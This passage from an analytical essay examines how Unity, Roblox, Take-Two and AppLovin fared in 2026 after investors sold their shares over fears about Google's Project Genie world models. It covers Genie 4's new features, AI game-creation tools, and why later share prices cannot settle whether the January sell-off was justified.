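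Genie 4 was more capable but did much less damage to share prices, which gives the critics some support. That support is limited because investors who concluded in January that world models would improve quickly had already allowed for something like Genie 4, and a product that only meets expectations should not move a share price much.

### Unity's engine grew slowly while its advertising took off

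Unity's engine business shows no sign of collapse. Create Solutions, the division that includes the engine, brought in $158 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 2% on a year earlier, and $165 million in the third, up 8%. According to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unity posts first profit since its IPO as Vector grows 126%* (2026), subscription revenue rose while income from cloud services and hosting fell. Unity expected the continuing part of the division to grow 4% to 6% in the fourth quarter.

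These figures count against the prediction of quick damage, but they do not show how many developers stayed. Unity had raised its prices, so its revenue could grow for a while even as customers left. Most small developers never paid Unity anything, so if they moved to another tool, Unity would lose subscription revenue only later, when fewer of them grew into paying customers.

Advertising explains most of the recovery in the shares. Unity's third-quarter revenue rose 32%, or about $151 million, to $622 million. The engine division contributed about $12 million of the increase, and advertising contributed nearly all the rest. Vector, the newer advertising system, grew 126% in a year. Williams (2026), in *What Unity Software (U) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, put growth at 59% excluding the businesses Unity had closed or sold.

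Unity also made its first quarterly profit since going public, with net income of $122 million compared with a loss of $127 million a year earlier. It still lost $248 million over the first nine months, mostly because it wrote down $270.5 million of intangible assets. Its shares jumped 22.8% on the results, according to FinancialContent's *Unity (NYSE:U) reports upbeat Q3 2026, stock jumps 22.8%* (2026).

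Dolphin Research had calculated that Unity's EBITDA would have to grow by more than 47% a year for three years to justify its earlier share price. In the third quarter, Unity's adjusted EBITDA rose 136%, from $109 million to $257 million. That was only one quarter, but Unity forecast a similar increase for the next. The results gave investors who had thought the shares too expensive in January a reason to reconsider, regardless of their views on world models.

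The higher share price therefore doesn't show how investors valued the engine. At $47.48 a share, and with about as many shares as in January, Unity was worth roughly $20 billion. Dolphin Research had valued the advertising business at $10 billion in February. If that value had since doubled, it would account for Unity's entire market value, leaving nothing for the engine. Unity's continuing advertising revenue grew 90% in the year to the third quarter, so a doubling is conceivable, although Dolphin's valuation presumably allowed for some of that growth. The engine's own sales, rather than the share price, make it very unlikely that investors considered it worthless.

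### Roblox lost users for other reasons

Roblox's results look much more like what the sellers feared. Its bookings, which count what players spend in the period, fell 12% in the third quarter to $1.7 billion. Revenue still rose 16%, because Roblox spreads the income from each purchase over later months, so the quarter included income from the strong sales of 2025. Daily users fell to 138 million, from 152 million a year earlier (Takahashi, 2026, *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%, but stock falls*). TSOH, an investor who favours the company, called this the first year-on-year drop in daily users Roblox had reported, and the fall in bookings the worst in its history.

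Most of the lost bookings came from the loss of users. Quarterly spending per daily user fell only about 3%, from roughly $12.70 to $12.30.

Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026) gives three reasons for the stalled growth. Growth was measured against a period when *Steal a Brainrot* and *Grow a Garden* were drawing record numbers of players. New safety and moderation tools had reduced engagement, and 64% of daily users had completed an age check. Roblox had also changed its recommendations to favour games that keep players for longer over games that earn money quickly.

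None of the three involves Google. Project Genie could hardly have taken many of Roblox's players, since it is open only to adults with an expensive subscription. Roblox says about 30% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use its platform every day. Its users also increased from 123 million in the second quarter, which does not suggest a steady drift to a rival.

Roblox expected bookings to fall by another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter. Takahashi reported that the shares were down 9% within an hour of the close on October 29, and by the next morning Mobilegamer.biz reported an after-hours loss of 19%.

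The critics' argument did not hold up well either. They had said that Roblox's network of players protected it, but Roblox lost 9% of those players in a year for reasons unrelated to world models. Dolphin Research warned in February that Roblox depends on simple games with short lives, which was a better guide to 2026 than either the fear of Genie or the faith in network effects.

### Take-Two and AppLovin

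Rockstar released *Grand Theft Auto VI* on November 19, a day after Genie 4 reached subscribers. First-day retail sales were $3.79 billion, according to Rockstar Games' *Grand Theft Auto VI Shatters Entertainment Box Office Records* (2026). Gematsu's *Grand Theft Auto VI tops $3.79 billion in day one retail sales* (2026) reports that Rockstar had sold 32.5 million copies before release. The previous game in the series took more than twelve years to sell 225 million copies.

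Retail sales normally include the part that shops and console makers keep, so Take-Two's own income from the day was smaller. Even so, the retail total was more than twice the company's net bookings for the last quarter of 2025. AktienCheck's *Take-Two-Aktie* (2026) reported that the shares rose on the news while the rest of the market dropped sharply.

The success of Rockstar's game showed that players were still interested in expensive handmade worlds, but few of the sellers in January had expected them to lose interest soon. Even Vanda had said games like this one would be safe for quite a long time. Rockstar also built most of the game before Project Genie existed, so its success is weak evidence of what a small team with AI tools might make in 2035.

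Analysts who called the January fall an overreaction were most confident about Take-Two, but its shares were slow to recover. On October 7 they were 16% below their price before the fall and 8% below their close on January 30, the day they fell.

AppLovin's business shows no obvious damage. Mobilegamer.biz reported that the company had record third-quarter revenue of $2.2 billion, up 55%. Cheap games could still lower the value of AppLovin's advertising space, and Google could still win over its customers, but either is unlikely to have begun while revenue was growing that fast.

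### How Project Genie changed

Google widened access slowly. On March 3 the app was still open only to adults in the United States with an AI Ultra subscription, McHugh-Johnson wrote. By April, Google offered it wherever it sold that plan.

The larger changes came in the autumn. In *Genie 4 is now available*, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced that AI Ultra subscribers could use the new model from November 18 and that members of the cheaper AI Pro plan could join a waiting list. A day later, gen-ai.news reported in *Google Opens Genie 4 World Model to Developers via Gemini API* (2026) that developers could build the model into their own software, which they could not do with the January app.

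People who kept using Genie 3 could now explore for up to three minutes instead of 60 seconds, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026). AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) lists further additions, including a way to chain worlds together and events that users can set off as they explore. Google had demonstrated such events in August 2025, so this part of the upgrade mostly delivered what it had already previewed. Unless Google has extended Genie 3's one-minute memory, users in three-minute sessions can now easily return to a place that is no longer in the model's memory.

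Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Genie 4 also generates sound, and its characters can talk to one another and react to events. During a session, users can type a request to change the weather or add a person. The resolution is still 720p.

For complicated events, Genie 4 works with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose Google model. Gemini divides the event into steps, monitors the scene as Genie generates it and adjusts the steps if the user interferes. This resembles the separate code in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but that code also recorded hidden facts. A model that monitors the scene can detect that a door has opened, but it can't detect whether the player has a key in a bag unless something else records it.

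Google acknowledges that objects and details can still drift. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a castle that has an extra tower when the visitor comes back round the corner. A film-maker trying out a shot might not mind, but in a game that people play for months, the castle has to have the same towers every time.

Genie has therefore improved about as quickly as the sellers predicted, but mostly in areas where it was already strong. Its memory doubled from one minute to two in fourteen months, which is fast, but at that rate it would still take more than ten years to cover a single day of play. Engineers are more likely to attach a stored record than wait for the memory to grow, and game engines already provide one.

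There is little sign so far of a successful commercial game that runs on a world model. Google still describes Genie 3 and Genie 4 as frontier research. At least one experienced developer thinks there is a business in the technology. By early November, Mobilegamer.biz had reported that Shaun Rutland, a co-founder of the mobile games company Hutch, was preparing a studio called Anorak for "interactive generative video".

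### AI that makes games for an engine

Unlike Genie, the AI tools that produced playable games in 2026 turned a written request into code, objects and rules, which an ordinary game engine then ran. Bromberg had promised investors something similar in February, a version of Unity AI that would make complete casual games from written prompts. Roblox had a "4D" tool, with interaction as the fourth dimension, that generates objects that both look and behave correctly, such as a car that a player can drive.

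Roblox went further with Build, a tool that makes a whole game from a prompt. It launched in New Zealand, Singapore, Serbia and Thailand, and by the end of October its 500,000 users had published more than 70,000 games. At most about one user in seven published a game, even though the tool removed most of the work of making one. That gives some support to van Dreunen's view that most players would rather leave the making to somebody else.

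Other evidence from Roblox goes against the critics. Baszucki told shareholders that AI had created almost all of two of the quarter's hits, *Break and Steal an Egg* and *Huss Valley*. Zelnick had said the idea of producing a hit at the push of a button was laughable. The two hits do not prove him wrong, since their makers probably did much more than push a button, but games made mostly by AI clearly had an audience. Baszucki concluded, in a remark Takahashi quotes, that "when anyone can create a game, what matters most is scaled distribution". That conclusion is convenient for Roblox, which owns a large distribution network, and it does not address what would happen if a larger network emerged.

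On October 7, Google announced a partnership with Unity, described in *Unity Climbs 4% as Google Partnership Opens Game Creation to Non-Coders* (Moadel, 2026). Google's experimental Playground lets adults make playable games from written prompts without coding. The games appear across Google's consumer products, with leaderboards and matchmaking, so people can find them and play together. The companies planned to release Unity Spark later in the year, which would keep the simple prompts but run on Unity's software and offer more advanced mechanics and 3D graphics.

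Unity's shares rose about 4% and Roblox's fell about 4%, while Take-Two's slipped 0.3%. Moadel's article reported these early prices at 9:11 a.m. in New York, before the market opened, so the moves at the close may have been different. A 4% change is fairly ordinary for Unity or Roblox.

The partnership is better evidence than the share prices. In January investors sold Unity because they thought Google had found a way to make games without an engine. Eight months later Google, which knew more about Genie's abilities than anyone, chose Unity's engine for its more advanced game-making product. Bromberg and Sweeney had predicted this, and it partly answers one doubt about their argument, whether Unity would be the company paid for an engine's work. Google could still replace Unity later or pay it very little.

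The partnership makes the investors who sold Roblox shares look more perceptive. They feared that Google would help ordinary people make games outside Roblox, and Playground does that, with the multiplayer features that Project Genie lacked. However, they were wrong about which technology would do it, and Playground's restriction to adults keeps it from many of Roblox's users for now.

### Why a later price cannot settle the question

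An investor who sold Unity shares at the close on Friday, January 30, received $29.10 each. Buying them back would have cost less than $21 a share on February 12 but $47.48 on November 24. Whether the sale looks shrewd or foolish therefore depends on the later date chosen, although that choice doesn't change what anyone could have known on January 30.

The shares also moved for reasons unrelated to the fear about Project Genie. Unity rose largely because of its advertising business, and Roblox fell after it could not repeat a year of hits. Judging the January price by later events would require separating out these effects, which no one can do precisely.

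Even a price that reflected only world models would reveal little, because the sellers were arguing about a risk. Suppose one investor gave Unity a 30% chance of losing most of its value to world models and another gave it 5%. The first would have thought a fall of 24% about right, and the second would have thought it far too large. Now suppose Unity escapes completely. The second investor had put the chance of that at 95% and the first at 70%, so someone who began undecided between them should now believe the second with a probability of:

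0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 0.58

If Unity went ten years unharmed, an undecided observer's confidence in the second investor's view would rise only from 50% to 58%. So far, ten months have passed, and they would contain a twelfth of the risk if the damage were equally likely to arrive at any point in the ten years. The first investor would have given Unity a 97.5% chance of getting this far unharmed, and the second 99.6%. The observer's confidence would therefore rise from 50% to about 50.5%.

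Subscriptions to Unity's engine, the number of new games developers start in it, and how long a world model can keep track of a game would all show which of the two investors is right sooner than the share price would, because they bear on the reasons for the fall.
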